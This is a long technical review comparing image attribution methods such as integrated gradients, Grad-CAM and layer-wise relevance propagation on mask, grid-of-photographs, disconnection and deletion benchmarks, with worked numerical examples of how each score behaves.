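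Larger models did not reliably score higher. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family, and the largest model had a significantly higher score in only 11.

On pneumothorax, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM in 10 of the 11 models, but every method was close to chance. The best score for integrated gradients was 0.032. The networks had still learned something about the task, since the ResNet-50 in the table ranked a scan with pneumothorax above one without it about 87 percent of the time. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have used cues outside the marked areas. They add that the small masks make the scores very sensitive to slight errors in position.

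The small size of the masks explains a low score for Grad-CAM better than it explains one for integrated gradients. An average pneumothorax mask has 709 pixels, while one cell of a ResNet's last grid covers 1,024. Integrated gradients assigns each pixel its own value, so its low score must come from scattered attributions, from a network that used other parts of the scan, or from both, and comparing the attributions with masks can't show which.

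#### Why the signed measure can't rank the two methods

Cedro and Chlebus also introduced Dual-Polarity Precision, which takes the sign of the scores into account. It rewards positive attribution inside the mask and negative attribution outside it:

$$\text{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positive attribution inside}}{\text{all positive attribution}} + \frac{\text{negative attribution outside}}{\text{all negative attribution}}\right)$$

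Grad-CAM's final step removes negative values, so the second term, the share of negative attribution outside the mask, is always zero and the highest possible score is 0.5. A signed map with randomly scattered scores also gets 0.5, so a perfect Grad-CAM map would only tie with it. If the mask covers 30 percent of the image, the random map has about 30 percent of its positive attribution inside the mask and 70 percent of its negative attribution outside, which average to 0.5.

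The chance level is different for Grad-CAM. Under Cedro and Chlebus's formula, it is half the fraction of the image that the mask covers, or about 0.15 on the pet images, although they give it as zero. On those images, Grad-CAM scored 0.225 with the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which means that 45 percent of its attribution lay on the animal.

Integrated gradients scored 0.500 on the same images, which shows only that the sign of its scores did not separate the animal from the background. Its map could still have concentrated on the animal. If 80 percent of the positive attribution and 80 percent of the negative attribution lay on the animal, the two terms would be 0.8 and 0.2, and their average would also be 0.5.

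#### Results on other collections

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports tests on VGG16 and ResNet-50 with 565 ImageNet photographs whose objects have pixel-level outlines. For methods with adjustable settings, the researchers chose the settings on 50 other photographs. They took the absolute values of the attribution scores before measuring how much fell inside the outline, so that positive and negative background noise could not cancel out.

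On that measure, the best existing method was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.613 on VGG16 and 0.711 on ResNet-50, ahead of both integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The paper's new method, which also passes scores backwards through the network, scored 0.685 and 0.719. Class activation maps and methods that alter the image did best in the pointing game and on the share of the top 1,000 pixels that fell inside the outline. As with the scattered and blurred maps, the best method depended on whether the measure counted the whole map or only its highest scores.

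Pointing game scores also depend on how the test treats ties. KernelSHAP, which hides segments of an image and gives every pixel in a segment the same importance score, reached 96.1 percent on a vision transformer when a hit required only one of the tied pixels to lie on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the top segment, KernelSHAP fell behind a method that had scored 85.5 percent.

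Object size affects raw scores even more. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, where boxes around the objects cover 44 percent of the image on average, and to brain scans, where tumours cover about 3 percent. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell inside the box in 89 percent of the photographs and inside the tumour in 20 percent of the scans. But the typical Grad-CAM map put 1.53 times as much weight on the objects as an evenly spread map would, and 1.65 times as much on the tumours, so by that standard it did no worse on the scans. The study did not include integrated gradients.

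### Scenes with a known target

Arras and colleagues wanted a test in which the background could not help the network. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids on a plain grey surface. Each scene comes with questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask outlines the object the question is about. Different questions about the same scene have different masks, so a map that only marks whatever stands out can't do well.

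The network Arras and colleagues tested has four convolutional layers for the image and a separate part that reads the question. Later layers combine the question with every pair of positions in the last convolutional grid and choose one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2 percent of 39,761 simple questions correctly. They scored the maps only for correct answers and used the settings that gave each method its best result on the simple questions.

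| Mask | Integrated gradients, mass | Grad-CAM, mass | Integrated gradients, rank | Grad-CAM, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of a simple question | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| The same, targets over 1,000 pixels | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Objects singled out by a complex question | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| All objects in the scene (simple questions) | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

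The average target of a simple question covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so chance accuracy is about 0.026. Grad-CAM's mass accuracy of 0.09 was better than chance, but integrated gradients scored almost eight times as high. Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy was 0.01, so for half of the questions almost none of its top pixels lay on the target.

The mass figures exaggerate the gap. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour scores, and the best for integrated gradients dropped negative scores and squared the rest. They did not square Grad-CAM's maps. Squaring makes a map more concentrated. If the target has a score of 3 and the background a score of 1, squaring raises the target's share from 75 to 90 percent. Rank accuracy is a fairer comparison because squaring positive scores doesn't change their order, and integrated gradients still led by 0.53 to 0.17.

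The choice of baseline also helped integrated gradients. Its best results came from using the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the surface. Pixels on the surface therefore get low scores whatever the network does, which probably explains much of the 0.97 for all objects. This can't explain the 0.71 for single targets, because attribution spread evenly over all the objects would have given the target only about 16 percent.

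With a black baseline, the usual default, integrated gradients scored 0.27 on both measures. That is still above Grad-CAM, but by a much smaller margin.

Layer-wise relevance propagation did better than either method on single targets, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72. This gives some indirect support to Concept Relevance Propagation, an internal-unit method that splits maps of this type by channel. The result shows that the channel maps can add up to a well-placed total, but individual maps could still be wrong.

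In another kind of test, researchers plant a clue in the images, like the bright corner in the handwritten digits or the letter tags on the taxis described earlier. The clue's location is a good mask only if the network relies on the clue, so researchers have to check this by removing or swapping it. Arras and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of artificial flowers in which the colour of the petals or the stem mainly determines the class. Each image contains a single flower of a fixed size, so the benchmark can't show whether a method picks the right object from several.

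### Why the rankings reverse

The answer depends partly on the target's size relative to a cell of Grad-CAM's grid. The last convolutional grid is 7 by 7 in both ResNet-50 and the CLEVR network. The next table orders the rank accuracies by how many cells an average target would fill.

| Test | Cells filled | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 14.6 | 0.458 | 0.358 |
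| COVID-19, ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 0.266 | 0.201 |
| CLEVR, all objects | 7.9 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| CLEVR, targets over 1,000 pixels | more than 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CLEVR, all single targets | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Pneumothorax, ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

Grad-CAM does better where the target is large and mostly in one or two pieces. Its smooth heatmap covers such a target well, while the scattered pixel scores of integrated gradients leave gaps in it and put stray points on the background. Integrated gradients does better where targets are small. The row for all CLEVR objects fits this pattern because its 7.9 cells are divided among six or seven separate objects.

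Grad-CAM shows the same limit on the brain scans of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. Pituitary tumours fill about 0.9 of a grid cell, and Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside them in only 1.3 percent of scans, no better than a randomly placed point. Meningiomas fill about three grid cells, and the highest-scoring pixel fell inside them in 46.9 percent of scans.

Cedro and Chlebus doubt that resolution explains all the differences. Feature permutation is also coarse because it scores whole patches, but its results followed a different pattern from Grad-CAM's. On pets, for example, it scored lower than integrated gradients in most of the convolutional networks.

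Coarseness can't fully explain the CLEVR result either, where 9 percent of Grad-CAM's map fell on the target. If Grad-CAM had marked only the cell containing the centre of an average-sized square target, between 32 and 66 percent of the map would have fallen on the target, even after enlarging the grid blurred that cell into its neighbours. The exact share would have depended on how the target lined up with the grid.

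The rest probably comes from the design of the network. Its convolutional layers never receive the question, so their activations are the same for every question about a scene. Only the gradients can single out the object a question is about, but Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions. Arras and colleagues also blame this averaging. Channel weights are a poor substitute for the gradients at each position, because the last layer has only 24 channels and CLEVR has 96 combinations of colour, shape, size and material. In ResNet-50, the averaging loses nothing at the last layer, as explained earlier.

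Changing the network can reverse the ranking even when the images and masks stay the same. On pets, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM in both vision transformers, 0.350 to 0.313 in the smaller one and 0.328 to 0.315 in the larger. Both transformers have 14 by 14 grids, which are finer than ResNet-50's, so low resolution does not explain Grad-CAM's lower scores.

The grey surface in CLEVR gives the network almost no information, so attribution there is nearly always a mistake. But the network may have used the background in the pet photographs, so some of the attribution that integrated gradients placed there may have been correct. Grad-CAM may also have scored higher by spreading over parts of the animals that the network didn't use, as it did in Draelos and Carin's test.

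### What a mask can establish

A low mask score is strong evidence against a method only if the network could not have found its answer outside the mask. Questions about colour in CLEVR come closest to meeting this condition, because an object's colour is visible on the object itself. On those questions, mass accuracy was again 0.09 for Grad-CAM and was 0.70 for integrated gradients, so Grad-CAM clearly misplaced the evidence in this network. Questions about shape provide a weaker test, because an object's shadow can reveal its shape and the masks leave shadows out.

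Even in CLEVR, a mask marks what the network should have looked at. In one scene, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". No method put any attribution on the ball, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the network had looked at a small brown cylinder instead. A faithful explanation would score zero in this case, which is why they excluded wrong answers from the averages.

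For photographs and medical scans, agreement with a mask is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, and researchers can raise a method's mask score without making its maps more faithful.

The new method in *Playing the Network Backward* has a setting that concentrates the map on the strongest paths through the network. On a vision transformer, tuning this and other settings to fit the outlines raised the share of attribution inside them from 0.509 to 0.711. The tuned maps did worse than the originals on all three tests that removed the highlighted pixels.

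## Comparing the methods at the same depth of the network

Integrated gradients usually traces the class score back through every layer to the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM usually stops at the last convolutional layer and does not explain how earlier layers produced its activations. The tests on pet photographs and CLEVR scenes used both methods this way, so the scores reflect both the method and the depth at which it was applied.

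Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, separated the two effects. They treat a network as two parts, one after the other:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

An attribution method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, which takes the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as input. When integrated gradients scores pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing, so the method explains the whole network. When Grad-CAM is applied at its usual layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers. In VGG19, which has 16 convolutional layers and is a deeper version of VGG16, that leaves little more than the three fully connected layers to explain. In ResNet152, it leaves an averaging step and a single fully connected layer.

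Rao and colleagues call this a significantly easier task. It also doesn't identify which pixels produced the last layer's activations. In VGG19, a unit in that layer can respond to a patch 252 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel photographs the network normally takes.

Both methods can work at any depth. Integrated gradients can divide the score among a hidden layer's activations, and Grad-CAM can use the channels of an earlier layer or even the three colour channels of the photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore applied each method at the same set of layers.

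### Four photographs in a square

To score the maps, they used an existing test called the grid pointing game:

1. Select ImageNet photographs that the network classifies with at least 99 percent confidence.
2. Arrange four of them, all from different classes, in a 2 by 2 square of 448 by 448 pixels.
3. Run the network on the whole square and make an attribution map for the class of one photograph.
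4. Divide the positive attribution inside that photograph by the positive attribution in the whole square.

The score, $L$, is the mass accuracy from the previous section, with the photograph as the mask and negative attributions left out. A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 0.25. Because of the confidence threshold, each photograph probably contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three.

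Unlike an object outline, the grid doesn't penalise a map for marking the background. If a network recognises a bird by the water behind it, marking the water counts as correct because it lies in the same cell as the bird. However, a grid of four photographs looks unlike anything in the training data.

Rao and colleagues built 500 squares for each network and explained all four classes in each, giving 2,000 maps per method and layer. They tested twelve methods on VGG19 and ResNet152 at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. They used bilinear interpolation to enlarge the maps from inside the network to the size of the image.

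### What changed with depth

At the input, integrated gradients assigned positive scores nearly as often in the grid's other photographs as in the correct one. Grad-CAM did even worse there. On VGG19, its median score was below 0.25, and its maps traced edges in all four photographs regardless of class.

At the final layer, integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so the large difference between them in ordinary use came mainly from the choice of layer. Rao and colleagues then checked every depth in seven convolutional networks and found the same trend, with integrated gradients improving steadily from the input to the final layer and Grad-CAM staying poor until close to the end.

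For ResNet152, the agreement at the final layer follows from the formulas. As explained earlier, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients loses no information at that layer. If the baseline activations are zero, integrated gradients therefore gives the same map as Grad-CAM, apart from the negative values that Grad-CAM removes and the grid score ignores. VGG19 has three fully connected layers after its final convolutional layer, so the two maps can differ, and their similar scores could only be found by experiment.

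The middle layer matters most for the sports car comparison. Rao and colleagues used conv4_1, the ninth convolutional layer of VGG19, which corresponds to the VGG16 layer that Leino and colleagues used. Neither integrated gradients nor Grad-CAM localised well there, so starting from inside the network is not enough to produce a well-placed map, at least when the map combines the whole layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation scored well at all three depths, so a method can explain the whole network and still do well on the grid. But its good scores depended on a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With little or no extra weight, the maps at the input localised poorly.

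Rao and colleagues think the successful versions work because they preserve the signs of the final layer's scores. The pixel map then depends largely on where the evidence is located in the final layer. It also neglects negative contributions in the intermediate layers, which are part of what the network computes.

### Disconnecting the other photographs

A low grid score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. In one square, two of the photographs showed different kinds of dog, and features of one dog raised the classifier's score for the other kind, so a faithful map would have marked both dogs.

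Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own copy of the classifier, which receives no activations from the other three. Pixels in the other photographs can't affect the score, so any attribution to them is a mistake. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so the test also detects methods that mark anything resembling that class.

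Integrated gradients was nearly perfect on this test at every depth. For any pixel $i$ in a disconnected photograph, the gradient is zero along the whole path, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 0\,d\alpha = 0$$

The axiom sensitivity(b) guaranteed this result before anyone ran the experiment. Scores were slightly lower at deeper layers only because enlarging the maps spread some attribution across the borders.

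Grad-CAM often credited both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 on each of two dogs and 0 on the other two photographs, with one position per photograph. The gradient is 1 at the top-left dog and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and multiplies each activation by that average:

| Photograph | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients at this layer |
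|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, dog | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right, dog | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM scores 0.5 and integrated gradients scores 1. LayerCAM, which keeps the gradients separate, didn't make this mistake in the experiments.

This is a real fault, but it doesn't affect every network. To build DiFull, Rao and colleagues had to remove the step that averages each channel over the whole image. An ordinary ResNet keeps that step, so both dogs would contribute to the score and it would be correct for Grad-CAM to mark both. The fault matters for classifiers that treat positions differently, such as the CLEVR network. Rao and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to rely on one fixed region of the image.

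A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the separate classifiers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole square. Pixels just across a border can then affect a photograph's score, as they could in a normal network. Its results were very similar to DiFull's. Integrated gradients put attribution outside the right photograph only in a narrow strip along its edges.

#### How much a pass proves

Rao and colleagues describe a high DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method, because the test doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right pixels within the correct photograph. A map made by multiplying each pixel's gradient by a random number would also pass. At the input, integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull but poorly on the ordinary grid, so a map can avoid regions that can't affect the output and still be very noisy.

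Layer-wise relevance propagation also passed, but Rao and colleagues made it fail without changing the network's output. They inserted a layer with two extra units. One sums the activations from the disconnected photographs, the other computes the negative of that sum, and the next layer adds the two, so they cancel. A propagation rule that follows only positive contributions still sent almost all the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

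This trick can't affect the scores integrated gradients gives to pixels, because they depend only on the function the network computes. It can affect a picture of a single unit. Each of the two extra units would change the output if it changed alone, so a ranking by internal influence could select one of them. Its picture would then show photographs that had no effect on the prediction. This network is contrived, but Shu's experiments, described earlier, suggest that channels in trained networks also carry background that largely cancels when the network adds the channels together.

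### Blurring the pixel scores

The poor result for integrated gradients at the input could mean that its scores contain little information about the correct photograph, or that noise hides the information. Rao and colleagues tested this by blurring the finished maps with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours. They tried filters from 9 to 257 pixels wide and set the standard deviation to a quarter of the width.

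On VGG19, wider filters gave better grid scores. With the 257-pixel filter, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though the integrated gradients explanation covered the whole network.

An invented example shows how blurring can have such a large effect. Suppose each photograph has four pixels. Integrated gradients gives +5, −3, +5 and −3 in the right photograph, and +4, −4, +4 and −4 in each of the other three. The totals are 4 and 0, so the map already favours the right photograph. But the grid score ignores negative values, which leaves 10 inside and 24 outside:

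$$L = \frac{10}{10 + 24} \approx 0.29$$

That grid score is barely above chance. Averaging the scores within each photograph first gives +1 for the right photograph and 0 for the others, which raises the grid score to 1. Rao and colleagues also saw positive and negative scores separate after blurring in real maps. One square included photographs of a dog and a wolf, and the unblurred map for "dog" marked both animals. After blurring with a 129-pixel filter, only the dog had positive scores. That map came from input times gradient, a related method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient at the photograph itself.

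Blurring also made integrated gradients succeed and fail on the same squares as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's grid scores at the input and Grad-CAM's at the final layer. A value of 1 means both methods ranked the squares in the same order.

| Method at the input | Network | No blur | 17 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
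| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlation for integrated gradients on VGG19 peaked at 0.78 with the 129-pixel filter and fell to 0.72 with the filter that beat Grad-CAM. On ResNet152, the correlation tripled but reached only 0.48. The correlations are between scores for whole squares, so a high value doesn't mean that the two methods marked the same pixels. However, Rao and colleagues found that the maps looked alike in examples from across the range of scores, including squares on which Grad-CAM did badly.

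Blurring reduces resolution. A Gaussian blur merges two equally bright spots that are less than about two standard deviations apart. The 257-pixel filter has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, so it would merge such spots if they were less than about 128 pixels apart. That is more than half the width of each photograph, which is only 224 pixels. In a photograph of a sports car, a wheel and a door handle might well merge.

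The grid test doesn't penalise this loss, because it measures only whether a method identifies which of four photographs matters. The result is good evidence that integrated gradients at the input contains the coarse information Grad-CAM displays. It doesn't show whether the finer detail of integrated gradients is correct, because the blur removed that detail.

Rao and colleagues found that, on VGG11 and ResNet18, a 129-pixel blur of integrated gradients gave clearly better grid scores than SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. They ran SmoothGrad with 15 copies and used the best of several noise levels. The blur needed no extra runs of the network, but it slightly lowered the DiFull scores because some attribution leaked across the borders.

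#### Why the architecture matters

On networks from the ResNet family, blurring still helped integrated gradients but did not systematically improve input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that shifts and rescales each channel so that its values centre on zero. The VGG networks in the main tests lack this step. When the team tried a VGG network that had it, blurring no longer helped input times gradient.

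Their explanation is that centring the activations on zero makes the signs of the activations close to random. A contribution to the next layer is a weight multiplied by an activation, so it changes sign when the activation does. The constants that the network adds after centring then carry much of the information about whether a feature counts for or against a class, and input times gradient leaves them out. In a ReLU network, its scores add up to the logit minus everything the constants contributed, so averaging the scores over a region can't recover their contribution.

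Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores add up to the full change in the output whether or not the network uses batch normalisation. This may be why blurring still worked for it.

### Repeats and complications since then

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the comparison at the input and the final layer with twelve methods, on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They also required important pixels to be stable, so they made 100 noisy copies of each image and marked the top-ranked pixels in each. A pixel counted as reliably important only if a statistical test showed that it would stay in the top group in more than 75 percent of noisy copies. Their grid score is the share of these reliable pixels that fall in the right photograph.

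Most methods again localised better at the final layer, and Grad-CAM again did worse than chance at the input. More surprisingly, integrated gradients at the input had one of the highest grid scores on Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, yet almost none of its pixels passed the stability test. The few that passed tended to lie in the right photograph. Anani and colleagues suggest that the test filters out misplaced positive scores, which fits the finding that noise hides useful information in these maps.

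The exception was VGG-11, where the gradient methods localised poorly at the input. Anani and colleagues attribute this to its lack of skip connections, the shortcuts that help gradients travel through a ResNet. But in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the 2022 version of the study by Rao and colleagues, blurred integrated gradients at the input beat final-layer Grad-CAM on VGG-11. The input attributions for that network therefore contained information about location, though they were too noisy for the stability test.

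A more serious complication comes from Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*. They found that grid scores depend heavily on how the last layer was trained, even when the rest of the network stays the same. The cause is that softmax looks only at differences between logits. If $w_c$ is the last layer's list of weights for class $c$ and $a$ its input, adding the same list $d$ to every class gives

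$$(w_c + d)\cdot a = w_c\cdot a + d\cdot a$$

Shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, but it can greatly change the attribution map for a single logit. The layer-wise relevance propagation map for "bighorn", a wild sheep, scored 65.7 percent with one last layer and 11.9 percent with another, although the two layers gave identical predictions. Integrated gradients can have the same problem when it explains a logit, because the shift changes the logit.

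Subtracting one class's logit from another's removes the shift, since $d\cdot a$ occurs in both. The answer to a comparative question like the one Leino and colleagues asked, such as "why sports car and not convertible?", therefore doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice. This advantage applies equally to integrated gradients and to internal units.

Gairola and colleagues also trained last layers with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so discourages such shifts. On a ResNet-50 trained with labels, this raised the grid score of integrated gradients from 14 to 28 percent and that of Grad-CAM from 16 to 42 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. Changing only the last layer therefore widened Grad-CAM's lead from 2 percentage points to 14.

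The rest of the network also affected the scores. Integrated gradients scored between 69 and 83 percent on three ResNet-50s trained on unlabelled images, even though all three had the same kind of last layer. A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

### Whole layers and selected units

These experiments all test maps that combine every channel of a layer. None ranks units by influence and shows only what drives the top few, as Leino and colleagues did. Good localisation at the final layer therefore supports whole-layer maps from that depth, but gives little direct support to pictures of what drives individual units in conv4_1.

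Depth also complicates comparisons with unit pictures. Unlike Grad-CAM maps, they go back to the pixels, but they start from the chosen unit instead of the class score. For a unit in VGG16's conv4_1, the path back covers only eight of the network's sixteen layers of learned weights. This shorter path may help make the picture look cleaner than a map of the class score.

The grid could test unit pictures directly. A patch 60 pixels wide usually lies entirely within one photograph, so an analyst could record how often the top unit's patch falls in the correct one, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance. This result could be compared with how often the 60-by-60-pixel patch with the highest total integrated-gradients score falls in the correct photograph. Both methods' patches would then be the same size, and summing the pixel scores would let their noise cancel.

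## Tests that remove features or scramble the model

In removal tests, researchers edit the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and record how the classifier's output changes. Unlike scoring a map against a mask or a grid of photographs, this doesn't require knowing beforehand where the evidence is. In randomisation tests, researchers replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, without changing the image, to see whether the map depends on what the classifier learned.

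### Deletion and insertion

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, call deletion the most widely used way to test the faithfulness of attribution maps. It has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a neutral value, such as the average colour.
3. Run the classifier on the edited image and record its score for the class.
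4. Repeat with the next few percent.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the score falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. Nielsen and colleagues also ran both tests with randomly ranked pixels as a control, because a classifier usually gets worse no matter which pixels are removed.

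An invented classifier that divides a photograph into four patches (wheel, roof, road and sky) shows how the tests work. Its "sports car" score is 0.1 for a blank image. The score rises by 0.6 if the wheel, the roof or both are visible, and by 0.2 if the road is. The sky has no effect. Map A ranks the patches in the order wheel, roof, road, sky, and map B in the order wheel, road, roof, sky.

| Patches removed or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
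|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each patch is a quarter of the image, so the area for map A under deletion is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.45$$

Deletion favours map A and insertion favours map B. Either the wheel or the roof is enough to raise the score, so the score falls only when both are gone. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two tests gave contradictory results on real networks, and they take this as a sign that the tests may not be measuring faithfulness. The example suggests a milder reading, that deletion and insertion measure different things about the same network.

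### Unfamiliar images and retraining

The main objection to both tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2016, is that the score may drop only because the edited image looks unnatural. A grey patch, for example, has sharp edges that the classifier never learned to handle.

The strangeness can also depend on the shape of the map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their layer map on 180 brain scans, one from a single coarse layer and one that adds a finer layer. The two scored almost the same on insertion (0.845 and 0.847), but the finer map did clearly worse on deletion (0.510 compared with 0.453). They attribute this to the finer map removing scattered pixels, which damages the image less coherently than removing a solid block. If they are right, deletion may favour smooth maps like Grad-CAM's over the speckled maps of integrated gradients, regardless of which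 features the network used.

One fix is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network on the edited training images so that such images are no longer unfamiliar, and measure how much accuracy drops. Under ROAR, many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026).

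One drawback of retraining is that the new network can infer the class from the shape of the removed area. If a map marks a swan exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a swan-shaped hole, which the network can learn to recognise. The deleted pixels would then appear unimportant even though the map was accurate.

ROAR also tests each map on a different network from the one it explains. Elangovan and Ting's experiments with chest X-rays suggest how much this can matter. They compared maps from early in training, when most of each network was frozen, with maps from the end, using only images that the networks classified correctly both times. On a scale where 1 means no change, the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had an average overlap of 0.690 on a DenseNet but only 0.383 on a ResNet.

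Nielsen and colleagues avoid removal altogether. Their own test, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and measures the loss of accuracy. Plain gradients came out as the best method, but the design makes that likely. For a small change $\Delta x$, the output changes by about

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$$

For changes of the same overall size, this sum is largest when $\Delta x$ is proportional to the gradient. A plain gradient map should therefore do well even if the network's score has levelled off and the gradient marks the wrong pixels.

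### The In-Domain Single-Deletion Score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found a way to make edited images familiar to the classifier without giving away the class or training a separate network for every method. They divide each photograph into 16 equal patches and replace one patch at a time with zeros. For each patch, they record how far the logit of the correct class drops and sum the attribution scores, then check whether the two quantities rank the patches in the same order.

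The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, $r$, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $a_{n,m}$ is the total attribution in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $d_{n,m}$ is the drop in the logit, the score is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\big)$$

An invented photograph with four patches shows the calculation, and also how a mask would score the same maps.

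| Patch | Drop in logit | Map C | Map D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3.0 | 50 | 60 |
| Door | 0.4 | 40 | 10 |
| Road | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of attribution on the car | | 90% | 70% |

Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the network for 30 passes through the training images, deleting one random patch from half of them. The test has the same mix of edited and intact images, because it compares each edited image with its original. Because the deleted patch is random, its position contains no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test all the methods.

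Fine-tuning seems to have made only small changes to the network that the maps are supposed to explain. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1 to 76.9 percent. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, accuracy was 41.9 percent before fine-tuning and 54.0 percent after. The probability that the network assigned to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, whereas ResNet-50 and VGG16 differed by 0.133.

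#### Integrated gradients against Grad-CAM

The study covers 23 attribution methods, including several variants of integrated gradients, two methods for vision transformers and two networks designed to be easy to explain. The next table gives results for some of these methods on ResNet-50, and higher scores are better in every column. "Original network" is the same test without fine-tuning. "Gradual deletion" removes more and more of the image in 32 steps. FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated bird images from which researchers can delete a wing or a beak without making the image unfamiliar to the network.

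| Method | IDSDS | Original network | Gradual deletion | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.523 | 0.554 |
| Plain gradients, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline, absolute values | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 | 0.515 |
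| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.479 |

Grad-CAM led clearly in the two tests that use unfamiliar images, while integrated gradients led in the two that don't. On ResNet-50, the order reversed because Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.342 to 0.236, while the score for integrated gradients with a random baseline hardly changed. Grad-CAM's lead in ordinary removal tests may therefore come partly from the use of unfamiliar, edited images, although fine-tuning also changes the network slightly.

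Integrated gradients led by only 0.019, and only with a baseline of random pixel values. With the zero baseline it scored lower than Grad-CAM, even though the test fills patches with zeros. Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds and got almost the same ranking each time, so the order is stable, at least for ResNet-50.

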